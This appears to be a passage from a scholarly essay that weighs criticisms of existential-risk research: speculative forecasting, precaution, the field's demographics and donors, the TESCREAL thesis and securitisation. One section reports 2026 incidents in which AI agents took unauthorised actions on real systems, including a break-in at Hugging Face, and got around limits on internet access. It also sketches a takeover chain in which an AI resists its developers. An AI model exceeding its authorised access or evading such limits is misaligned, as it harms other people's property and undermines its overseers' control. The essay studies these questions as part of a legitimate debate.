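He also quoted the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring them close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But if their speed rose by the same number of bits each year, they would reach only about 22 letters a minute by 2020. If it instead multiplied by 20 every four years, they would match someone speaking 150 words a minute by about 2013. Two measurements are not enough to determine which projection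 is right. Nordmann doubted that there was a trend to extend, since he saw no path from controlling a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts.

Applied to existential risk, the reasoning he criticises would run as follows:

1. Nobody can show that a particular catastrophe is impossible.
2. If nobody can show that a catastrophe is impossible, people should take it seriously.
3. If people should take a catastrophe seriously, they should spend money and effort on preventing it.
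4. People should therefore spend money and effort on preventing this one.

The second premise is false if taking something seriously means giving it a probability large enough to act on. Nobody can prove that the wizard in Pascal's mugging is a fraud. The same reasoning would also support opposite policies, because nobody can rule out that advanced AI will kill everyone, or that a plague will kill everyone because people did not build the AI that would have stopped it. The lack of a disproof justifies a probability above zero, but a probability large enough to act on requires evidence.

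Nordmann accused Bostrom of reasoning in this way. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He added that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI made "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years.

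Nordmann read this as a step from uncertainty to equal probability. That reading is unfair, because Bostrom gave no probability in the passage and asked only that people consider the possibility. Anyone planning for 2050 needs some view on the question. But "could well" implies that the chance is substantial, and nothing in the passage shows that it is.

They also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. People who want action against global warming have to show that the threat is real. In another 2006 paper, Bostrom and Ord reversed the burden for human enhancement. Someone who opposes raising people's intelligence probably opposes lowering it too, so they asked such a person to explain why the present level should be best. Nordmann compared this to creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is too harsh, since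 creationists reject much existing evidence. Societies sometimes put the burden on those who object to a change and sometimes on those who want it, as when regulators make a company show that its drug is safe. A writer who shifts the burden should justify doing so, for example by comparing the harm from being wrong in each direction.

Nordmann worried that rejecting all "if and then" arguments might also rule out reasonable forecasts. He thought forecasts of global warming were reasonable because people had first checked that the trend was real or highly plausible, and because the forecasts assumed no scientific breakthrough. For new technologies, he suggested examining research that is already funded and questioning the vision that justifies it. By this test, AI is a much better subject now than in 2007, because some of the world's richest companies are spending heavily to build machines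 that match or surpass people. Critics who follow Nordmann's method would still examine that aim and the present research, not the ethics of life after the companies succeed.

### Whether speculation wastes attention

Nordmann also considered ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, develop this into an argument about justice. They argue that philosophers who study imaginary problems take attention away from people who suffer from famine, exploitation or unequal health care today.

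They give the example of the geneticist Francis Collins, who in 1999 imagined a 23-year-old patient in 2010. The patient would take a battery of genetic tests, and a doctor would use the results to prescribe drugs against future heart disease. By 2010, genetics had changed medicine far less than Collins envisioned.

Whether speculation is justified also depends on its purpose. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts extreme examples in basic moral philosophy if there is reason to think a moral principle should hold even in such cases. He finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics, where they may draw attention away from more urgent problems. Bostrom's calculation of future lives belongs partly to both, because it tests a theory of value and he also uses it to set priorities.

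In a 2008 article that King and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that if ethicists avoided everything too speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance on where their work might lead, and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. In her view, people should ask how much good a line of study would do, whether its subject is current or remote. A severe enough outcome may deserve preparation even if it is highly unlikely.

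The history of genetics gives her some support. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, including what employers and insurers might do with genetic information. King and colleagues concede that this early work helped people write suitable guidelines and laws, although the expected timescales were wrong. They also point out that scientists have been wrong in the other direction, for instance when they thought cloning mammals was impossible.

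Roache's reply refutes a general rule against speculation, but it does not settle how much to spend on it. A philosopher cannot estimate how much good a study of extinction would do without some idea of how likely extinction is. If severity can make up for any degree of improbability, the problem of fanaticism returns.

A reason to investigate a danger may be too weak to justify acting on it, which can demand much more. A physicist might reasonably spend a month checking whether a new kind of bomb could ignite the atmosphere simply because nobody had yet ruled it out. The same reason would not justify a police state to prevent it. The third premise of the argument about possibility also fails, because a danger can deserve a month's study without deserving an expensive programme.

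### What 81 papers assumed

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite Nordmann's idea of foreshortening in a review of academic papers on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science for works that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that discussed uncontrollable or rogue AI. They found 233 records, of which 45 were duplicates. They read the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110. They then read these in full and dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81.

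At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and coded it on a common sheet. They looked at how the paper defined AI and connected it to existential risk, how it dealt with time, probability and plausibility, and which material, economic and social conditions it discussed.

Many of the papers compared AI with humans, often by its results in games or standard tests. A sizeable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tended to assume that machines would acquire them. Calculated dates and probabilities were very common; one paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

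Almost none of the papers discussed what a dangerous AI would need in order to exist, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support. Thorstad was an exception, arguing that hardware improvements were slowing and research was becoming less productive, so AI might not improve at an ever faster rate.

This last finding matters most, because present conditions determine whether the "if" will come true. A writer who predicts a date without considering the supply of chips ignores evidence that could change it. The finding about consciousness is less damaging, because a computer virus can spread out of control without being conscious, and so could an AI. It is easy to criticise papers that assume conscious machines, but their mistake does not affect arguments that depend only on what an AI can do.

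Bareis and colleagues describe these patterns with words such as "many" and "almost no" but give no counts, so a reader cannot tell whether 30 papers calculated dates or 60. Their search also missed preprints, company reports and most books, although they acknowledge that work without peer review dominates the debate. Ord's case for taking AI seriously, for instance, is in a book. The review therefore describes what two databases contained in September 2024, which may not include the best arguments for the risk.

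They conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have in place of real ones, and not plausible developments that policymakers should put first. A review of arguments can't show that a danger is implausible, because even 81 bad arguments for it would only leave it unproven. That would take evidence about AI itself, of the kind Thorstad offered.

### Remedies that depend on foresight

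Good evidence of a danger does not tell people how to reduce it. Bostrom and Ord recommend "differential technological development", which means speeding up some technologies and slowing down others so that protection arrives before the danger. A government might pay for better vaccines and air filters, for example, while delaying research that makes viruses deadlier. Cremer and Kemp object that it is not clear how anyone could reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which technologies that do not yet exist will be riskier. Their objection suggests an argument against the whole strategy:

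1. Planners can make people safer by changing the order of inventions only if they can foresee which inventions will protect people and which will endanger them.
2. Nobody can foresee how technology will develop.
3. Planners therefore cannot know whether changing the order will make people safer.
4. They should therefore leave the order alone.

The first premise is too demanding, because planners can do better than chance without knowing the answer. The second is too sweeping. Air filters already exist, and people have good reason to think better ones would not start a pandemic. The strategy is most reasonable for inventions close enough to study, and least reasonable for technologies that may be 50 years away.

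Planners may be right to act even when they do not know whether they would help. Suppose a government considers a programme to study dangerous viruses before they spread. Doctors might use the results to design vaccines, or a terrorist might learn from them what to make. Three advisers agree that nobody can predict which will happen, but they make different guesses about the risk of extinction.

| Adviser | Chance that it helps | Effect if it helps | Effect if it harms | Expected effect |
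|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | Risk falls by 2 points | Risk rises by 1 point | Risk falls by 0.8 points |
| Ben | 50% | Risk falls by 1 point | Risk rises by 1 point | No change |
| Carla | 60% | Risk falls by 1 point | Risk rises by 3 points | Risk rises by 0.6 points |

Carla thinks the programme will probably help, but she opposes it because the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit. Ben's answer may look neutral, but it is also a guess, because he assumes that help and harm are equally likely and equally large. Ignorance alone does not show whether the expected effect is good, bad or zero, so it gives the government no reason to run the programme or to cancel it. Leaving things alone is not neutral either, because companies and armies already influence which inventions come first, for reasons that may have little to do with safety.

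A government can sometimes improve its chances by starting small. Suppose it first runs a pilot with a tenth of the programme's effect, which reveals whether the programme helps or harms. If the pilot helps, the government goes on to the full programme. If it harms, the government stops, and the risk has risen by only 0.3 points. On Carla's figures, this plan has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.3, an expected fall of 0.48 points. The possible harm that led her to object to the full programme is therefore a reason to try the pilot first. This works only if the pilot gives a clear answer and its effects can be undone. If researchers publish the recipe for a virus, for example, people will still have the recipe after the programme stops.

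Cremer and Kemp note that aligned AI, which does what people intend, is a common example of a protective technology. But a method that makes AI follow instructions better also makes the AI easier to sell. The method might prevent an accident, or it might attract investment that brings a more dangerous system sooner. Nobody can tell which effect is larger just by calling the method safety research.

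Cremer and Kemp have a point when they call outright bans simpler, because someone who bans a technology needs to know only that it is too dangerous, not the order in which several inventions should arrive. But a ban also requires foresight. It may delay a protective use of the same technology, so its supporters have to judge whether that protection would outweigh the danger.

Bostrom wrote that without technology, people's chances of avoiding existential risk would be "nil". This follows from his definition of existential risk, not from a forecast, so someone who rejects the definition can consider a permanent halt to technological development on its merits.

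### Fear as a guide

Some philosophers argue that people should act against catastrophe precisely because they cannot predict it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Hans Jonas held that nobody can fully foresee the long-term effects of technology. He proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people deliberately imagine the worst that a technology could do, because they often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it. He argued that when the existence of humanity is at stake, people should give more weight to a forecast of doom than to a forecast of bliss, because a person may gamble with his own life but has no moral right to gamble with everyone's.

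Jonas gives great weight to possibilities, so humanities scholars do not all oppose this kind of reasoning. He uses it differently from Bostrom, who weighs the dangers of technology against an enormous future it might make possible. Jonas would not risk humanity's existence for any improvement.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy goes further with what he calls "enlightened doomsaying". He thinks people often fail to prevent a catastrophe because they do not believe what they already know. He therefore asks them to regard the catastrophe as fixed in their future, so that it seems real enough to prevent. He illustrates this with the philosopher Günther Anders's version of the flood story. Noah puts on mourning clothes for people who will die tomorrow, and some of his neighbours then offer to help build the ark so that his prophecy will turn out false.

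If the neighbours succeed, their deaths were never fixed. Dupuy recognises this paradox and tries to solve it by keeping some uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen. His proposal is easier to accept as advice about motivation than as a theory of time. Even as advice it may backfire, since a person who believes that disaster is certain may give up. Nordmann draws on Dupuy's criticism of treating human beings as technical systems, but he warns against letting an imagined future govern the present, which is what Dupuy wants.

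The precautionary principle is a milder form of this thinking. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version does not specify what the measures should be. A stronger version would forbid any action that might cause a catastrophe.

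Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, calls it absurd to reject a project over any risk of annihilation, however unlikely, because every innovation carries a tiny risk of some unimagined disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary rule can also forbid doing nothing. If building advanced AI might end humanity and banning it might leave humanity helpless against an engineered plague, the rule forbids both, leaving a government that follows it with no permitted option.

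The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit worst-case reasoning to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, face outcomes they could not accept, and care little about what they might gain by taking the gamble. The outcomes must also be realistic. These limits keep worst-case reasoning from forbidding everything, but people then need evidence to decide which outcomes are realistic, and they must agree on what they would give up by refusing the gamble. Jonas could refuse it easily because he saw no duty to perfect human beings, while Bostrom believes that refusing it permanently would deprive humanity of most of its future.

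### The record since 2021

Bostrom's 2002 ranking put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology in 1986, had described tiny machines that copied themselves until they turned the world into "grey goo". As King and colleagues recount, he later accepted that manufacturing at this scale does not need self-copying machines, so governments could avoid the danger by prohibiting them. He also complained that the old fears were interfering with current research. By then, the most fruitful research had moved towards new materials for products such as circuits and textiles.

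Since Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 about stories of machines that nobody had built, AI has improved faster than most forecasters in the persuasion tournament expected. In 2002 nobody could rule out either grey goo or a hostile AI, so a government could not have decided which to prepare for by asking whether each could be ruled out. Later evidence made grey goo look less urgent and hostile AI more so.

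In 2026, AI systems took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July. These incidents are evidence for an important part of the argument that had previously depended mostly on laboratory tests and thought experiments such as Bostrom's paper-clip machine. People can now study cases in which AI agents exceeded the limits on their work and affected somebody else's property, so critics can no longer describe the loss of control over AI as purely imaginary. Bareis and colleagues could not consider these incidents in their review, because they searched for papers in 2024 and published their results in January 2026.

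The incidents do not establish that AI will cause extinction. Nobody has shown that the systems involved could have survived a determined attempt to shut them down, or could have killed people on a large scale. Their developers discovered what had happened and were able to pause training. An AI that ended humanity would have to overcome far more resistance, perhaps for a long time.

Suppose extinction by AI requires four things: developers build a system far more capable than today's, it acts against their wishes, people fail to stop it, and it then kills everyone. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the total risk at 6.25%. If the incidents convinced this person that the second step was certain, the total would double to 12.5%. A sceptic might agree about the first two steps but give each of the last two only a 1% chance. The sceptic's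 total would also double, from 0.0025% to 0.005%. Both would have learned something important about AI, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of 2,500.

They might also draw opposite lessons about the later steps. One could stress that the agents broke into another company's systems, and the other that people discovered the break-in. To make progress, they would need evidence about whether people can still stop a more capable AI once it starts resisting.

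Engineers can also use the incidents to choose remedies. When an agent gets around a limit on its internet access, engineers learn that the limit was too weak and can test a replacement rather than rely only on guesses about what will help. But a safeguard that works on today's agents may fail on more capable ones, and developers who trust it too much may build those agents sooner.

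## Whom the field represents

Engineers who judge a safeguard on an AI agent good enough, and researchers who advise governments about extinction, take risks on behalf of people they will never meet. Cremer and Kemp object that these researchers are a small and unusual group, that very rich people fund much of their work, and that most of the world does not share their values. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, one billionaire could fund researchers from 50 countries, and a group of Oxford graduates could hold ordinary moral views.

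The objection matters more because the researchers' work reaches policymakers. By 2021 the UN Secretary-General had discussed existential risk in a major report, Boris Johnson had cited Ord while prime minister, and a think tank was passing researchers' advice to the British government. Cremer and Kemp therefore call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw would be unlikely to produce. A random draw would also be unlikely to produce a panel of heart surgeons, so the complaint depends mostly on how much power the researchers have.

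### Who does the research

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic count of the field's authors in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. The team included Kemp, a leading critic of the field. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437 documents. They grouped documents that cited the same works and discarded groups that used the terms in another sense, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten groups.

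Effective altruists supply many of the field's recruits and ideas, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveys them regularly. *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, reports where that year's 2,078 respondents live. The table compares both groups with science in general, using the US National Science Foundation's count of articles for 2022 and a 2013 study of authorship by Vincent Larivière and colleagues.

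| Group | United States and Britain | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Research on existential and global catastrophic risk | about 60% of publications | about 75% of authors |
| Effective altruists who answered the survey | 48% | 69% |
| Science in general | about 17% of articles | just over 70% of authorships |
| World population | 5% | 50% |

The field is much more concentrated in two countries than science as a whole, but only slightly more male. The gender comparison is rough because Jehn and colleagues used software that guesses gender from first names. The ten most prolific authors are all men, and the imbalance varies by subject. About 85% of the authors who write on food supplies after a catastrophe are men, while those who write on pandemics and biotechnology are split almost evenly.

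Many of the most prolific authors work or have worked at one of four institutes: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster. Jehn and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for people outside the United States and Britain to enter the field.

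Their count, like Bostrom's search for papers on human extinction, covers only people who use the field's own terms. That is the right group to study when asking who speaks for the field, but it leaves out people such as a Brazilian who writes in Portuguese about drought and famine.

The survey of effective altruists is less direct evidence, since most of them do not study extinction and some extinction researchers dislike the movement, but it shows how narrow one important source of the field's recruits is. According to Elsey and Moss, only about 7% of respondents live in low- and middle-income countries, which are home to more than four in five of the world's people. Of all respondents, 75% were white and almost half were vegetarian or vegan, and the average age was 32. People chose whether to answer, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the rest of the movement.

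These figures partly support a well-known description by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI. Her article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) called the movement "an overwhelmingly white male group based largely out of Oxford University and Silicon valley". If race and gender are independent in the survey, about 52% of respondents are white men, a majority but not an overwhelming one. Only 5.7% live in the San Francisco Bay Area. But 72% of respondents in Oxford put themselves in the most engaged category, compared with 24% in the United States. Her description may therefore fit the most influential people better than the membership as a whole.

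### A community with its own forums and prizes

Where researchers come from matters less if they meet many people who disagree with them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how people who work on AI safety form a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It draws on web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

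The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and decides to work on the dangers of AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and follows research on the same community's forums. At each step the student gets ideas, friends and professional advice from overlapping groups of people.

Shazeda Ahmed described the research in the 2024 Overthink interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The team began in 2022 by looking at who received money from the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body. Many of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy and read the same few books by Bostrom, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill. These people often published on forums without peer review and built quickly on one another's posts.

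*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online magazine Transformer, suggests that by building their own intellectual world, the researchers escaped the slowness of universities but perhaps also lost some of the universities' strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly interprets Ahmed's study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture.

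The study is good evidence of how ideas and people move around, but weaker evidence of how widely people hold those ideas, because the Future Fund made many of its grants to strengthen this community. A team that starts from such a fund will mostly find well-connected people. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts. Many of them held the standard view that the main danger is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each opinion is, but they do show that people can share forums, funders and a reading list and still disagree about important questions.

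### Who pays

Cremer and Kemp listed some of the field's donors in a footnote to the 2021 version of their paper. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million and also gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire, co-founded the Cambridge centre. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute over $14 million, and paid $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington. By December 2021 it had also spent over $37 million on global catastrophic risk projects. Adding its grants on AI and biosecurity brings its total to about $332 million.

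Cremer and Kemp said their list was not comprehensive. They mentioned that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had helped fund a $25 million programme on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, but not how much he had given in all. In 2021 he gave the Institute cryptocurrency that its tax filing valued at about $665 million. This is twice Open Philanthropy's total, although the Institute could not necessarily sell the coins at that price. The FTX Future Fund paid out about $130 million in the first half of 2022 and closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and now also works with other donors.

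Governments and companies have since become important funders of AI safety research. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the large AI companies employ their own safety researchers. A complaint about a few philanthropists was therefore more accurate in 2021 than it is in 2026. But funding from an AI company creates a more obvious conflict of interest than funding from a philanthropist, because the company sells the product whose dangers its researchers assess.

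The two kinds of money are also connected. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested too. Someone who owns shares in an AI company would lose money if governments halted AI development. The same person may sincerely fear AI and have chosen the company that seemed most careful. Knowing who the donors are shows where to look for bias, but not whether they influenced any particular conclusion.

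Cremer and Kemp were both working at institutes on their list when they wrote *Democratising Risk*, which is evidence that donors do not control everything the field publishes. But one critical paper is little evidence about any papers that went unwritten because researchers feared for their next grant. A better test would compare the subjects and conclusions of researchers who depend on a single donor with those of researchers in secure university posts.

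### What philosophers believe

Cremer and Kemp write that only 23.6% of philosophers accept consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on its consequences. They take the figure from a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers. Total utilitarianism is one version of consequentialism, so it must have fewer supporters. Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with 1,785 philosophers, of whom 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32% favoured theories based on duties and rules, and 37% favoured theories based on virtue. The apparent rise in support for consequentialism may not be real, because respondents could choose more than one answer in 2020.

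By these figures, total utilitarianism is a minority view among philosophers, but every rival theory is too, so a field that adopted virtue ethics would be no more representative. The survey does support Cremer and Kemp's weaker claim that relying on any single moral theory is risky when informed people disagree so much.

Philosophers also disagree about the future that transhumanists hope for. The 2020 survey asked whether they would enter the "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that would give people any experiences they wanted. Only 13% said yes and 77% said no. Immortality, which transhumanists hope for, was more popular, with 45% choosing it and 41% rejecting it.

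Cremer and Kemp point out that when people deal with moral uncertainty by weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true, a theory they mostly reject can still have a large influence on their decisions. Suppose someone gives a weight of 10% to total utilitarianism and 90% to the view that only people now alive matter. Bostrom's one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in the risk of extinction is worth 100 million lives on the first theory and 80 on the second. The weighted sum is 10 million lives plus 72, so almost all of it comes from the theory with 10% of the weight. This result assumes that a life counts for the same amount in both theories, which many philosophers doubt. Someone could avoid it by treating the weights as votes instead of adding up the theories' values.

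### How bad people think extinction would be

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested public opinion on extinction in experiments published in 2019. They recruited 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. Participants compared three outcomes, as in Parfit's thought experiment: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying.

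Most people thought that humanity should prevent extinction. But fewer than a quarter of the British public saw the greater difference between 80% and everyone, as Parfit did. Other participants answered altered versions of the question:

- When the catastrophe struck zebras instead of humans, nearly half thought extinction uniquely bad.
- When it made people infertile instead of killing them, nearly half again thought so.
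- When survival would lead to a very long future better than today's world in every way, about three-quarters did.

In a separate sample of about 70 people devoted to reducing existential risk, over 80% thought extinction uniquely bad in the original version. The sample was small and came from effective altruist circles, but the gap between its answers and the public's is wide enough to show that the two groups differ on the question at the centre of existential risk work.

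Schubert and his colleagues concluded that most people focus on the immediate deaths and don't think much about the lost future. A defender of the field can say that the public would agree with Parfit if it thought about the matter longer. The infertility version supports this, because it removes the deaths without adding to the value of the future. The version that tells participants the future will be very good is weaker support, because many critics of the field reject that assumption.

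Public opinion doesn't fully match Narveson's position either. In nine further experiments with 5,776 people, published in 2022, Caviola and other colleagues found that participants thought it good to create new happy people, whereas Narveson was neutral about it. But participants also thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, which gives suffering more weight than a simple sum would.

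Most of these participants were British or American. The best evidence of concern about later generations in more countries comes from research on climate change. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one exercise, people wrote a letter for a child they knew to read as an adult, explaining what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. This raised support for climate policies by 2.6%, more than any other exercise. None of the exercises persuaded people to work harder at a tedious task that earned money for planting trees.

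So people in many countries respond to the claims of the next generation, but only slightly and mostly when doing so requires no sacrifice. A letter to a child also concerns a much nearer future than Bostrom's calculation, in which nearly everyone who matters will live thousands or millions of years from now. Nobody has yet asked a representative sample of the world's people what they want from a future that distant.

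### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 article, Gebru and Torres make a stronger charge about the field's values. They argue that much of the work on advanced AI, including work on its safety, grew out of a "bundle" of related movements they call TESCREAL. They trace this bundle to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism (a 1980s and 1990s movement to overcome ageing and other human limits), singularitarianism (the expectation that machines will soon surpass people and transform the world), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through the universe), Rationalism (the online community formed around Yudkowsky), effective altruism and longtermism.

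Part of their history is well established. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In 2002, Bostrom considered "dysgenic pressures" as a possible threat to humanity. In January 2023, he apologised for a 1996 email to an Extropian mailing list in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He said the email did not represent his views, then or now.

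Other parts of the field have different origins. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces fear of powerful machines to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. Physicists and peace campaigners issued the 1955 warnings about the hydrogen bomb. Third-wave researchers took many of their ideas from the study of earthquakes and floods.

Members of the seven movements also disagree with one another. In a 2023 reply, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory and objected that it groups people with opposed politics. Surveys give them some support. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that a sample of effective altruists seemed lukewarm about longtermism, although the bundle includes both movements. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective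 Altruism community members prioritize?* found that over a third of respondents to the 2024 survey put climate change near the top, while about as many would give it little or nothing. Gebru and Torres can answer that a bundle needs only overlapping members and ideas, which Ahmed's study found in AI safety. That makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative about what any particular member believes.

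The usual reply is that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. The geneticist Hermann Muller, who signed the 1955 warning about hydrogen bombs, had campaigned for eugenics for decades, but that did not make the bombs any less dangerous. The reply works for claims that people can check independently, such as whether a virus could kill everyone or whether an AI resists being shut down.

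No experiment will correct a value judgement such as the assumption that a more intelligent population is a better one, and the history of eugenics gives readers a good reason to look for that assumption in researchers' work. Transhumanism differs greatly from eugenics, since transhumanists generally want individuals and parents to choose for themselves, whereas American states forcibly sterilised over 60,000 people. Critics answer that many free choices can still leave disabled people worse off, for example if parents who decline a genetic test come under pressure to justify their decision. Neither side can settle this disagreement by tracing who influenced whom.

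*Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the eugenics thesis to explain why anti-Black racism is hard to address within AI safety. It also criticizes AI companies for designing their rules for catastrophic risk internally, without consulting the communities affected. The criticism may well be fair, but eugenics isn't needed to explain the practice, since companies in many industries prefer to write their own rules.

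### What an unrepresentative group can get wrong

Cremer and Kemp concede that the number of people who hold a view is not evidence for or against it. A field made up entirely of white men from Oxford could still estimate the risk from asteroids correctly. But a group's composition should, in some ways, affect how much other people rely on it.

People who already believe in a danger are more likely to study it. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, over 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God or leaned that way, against about 15% of philosophers overall. Perhaps studying the arguments convinced them, or perhaps believers chose the subject. The same doubt applies when researchers of existential risk give higher estimates than outsiders. Their average estimate is informative only if the reader can tell how much of it comes from what the researchers have learned and how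 much from who chose to enter the field.

People who read the same books tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 researchers each estimate a risk, with errors of the same typical size. If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of 100/(1 + 99ρ) independent researchers. That is about nine researchers if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured ρ for this field, but even a modest value would make a consensus much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent researchers. Recruiting from more countries would help only if the new researchers brought different information or assumptions. An Indian graduate who has spent five years on the forums current researchers use might add less than an Oxford historian who has never seen them.

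The composition of a group also affects which problems it works on. Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson found in 2021 that all-female teams of inventors were 35% more likely than all-male teams to patent something for women's health. In AI safety, *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a tendency to define the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. It defends a broader definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as research into why hiring software rejects women.

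A narrow definition of AI safety can be a sensible division of labour, just as cancer researchers do not have to study malaria. It becomes a problem when a government asks "AI safety experts" what to do about AI and hears only from people who study one kind of harm.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers reduce the effects of insularity by publishing their materials and disclosing how they tested their claims. Outsiders could then find errors without joining the community or knowing anyone in it. This would help correct factual mistakes, but published data cannot show whether a particular sacrifice is worth making.

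Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development would delay a medical treatment and so cause five million deaths. If the pause also reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million people now alive. Someone who cares only about the living and someone who shares Bostrom's concern for 10¹⁶ future lives should both accept it. If it reduced the chance by only 0.05 percentage points, it would save an expected four million of the living, and the first person should reject it. The second should still accept it, because on Bostrom's figures it would save an expected five trillion future lives. The choice depends on the researchers' values only in the second case, and the patients who would die waiting for the treatment may live in countries with hardly any researchers in the field.

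## Who may decide, and by what right

A ten-year pause in AI development would harm patients who had no say in it, and refusing the pause would expose everyone to a risk they had not chosen. Democratic governments usually settle such conflicts through ordinary politics, in which opponents can object, courts can intervene and a later parliament can change the law. Critics of existential risk research fear that officials will use the threat of extinction to justify bypassing these checks.

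### Treating extinction as a matter of security

Scholars of international relations call this process securitisation. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others, known as the Copenhagen School, developed the theory in the 1990s. A leader declares that something people value, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take measures it would otherwise reject, such as detention without trial. Leaders can securitise a real threat as well as an imaginary one.

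The political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) argued in *Existential Security* that security means protecting something from threats to its survival. Since people have created threats to the survival of humankind, he concluded that governments' security policy should protect humankind. National security protects a single state, and Sears thought it could make the danger worse. For example, two rival states that each build more weapons to feel safe may both end up less safe.

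The means of protection that Sears proposed include mutual restraint and resilience, which he expected states and global institutions to provide together. He did not have a world police force in mind, but a treaty to dismantle nuclear weapons would fit his description. He was more worried about governments doing too little than too much. In his dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he examined why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival, and found that success depends mostly on whether the great powers agree or compete. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies a similar approach to nuclear war and argues that governments have put maintaining the nuclear order ahead of removing the threat.

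Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcomed Sears's attempt to state a theory of security, which they thought the field had lacked. But they doubted that the theory could simply replace the state with humanity and otherwise stay the same. There is no world government to protect humanity, so national armies and intelligence agencies would do much of the protecting, under the direction of the most powerful countries. This arrangement might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

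They also objected to treating a risk as a threat. An army massing at a border is a threat, and the emergency ends when the army withdraws. A risk is only a condition that might one day lead to harm, such as widespread knowledge of how to alter viruses. Because such conditions never completely disappear, emergency measures against them may have no natural end.

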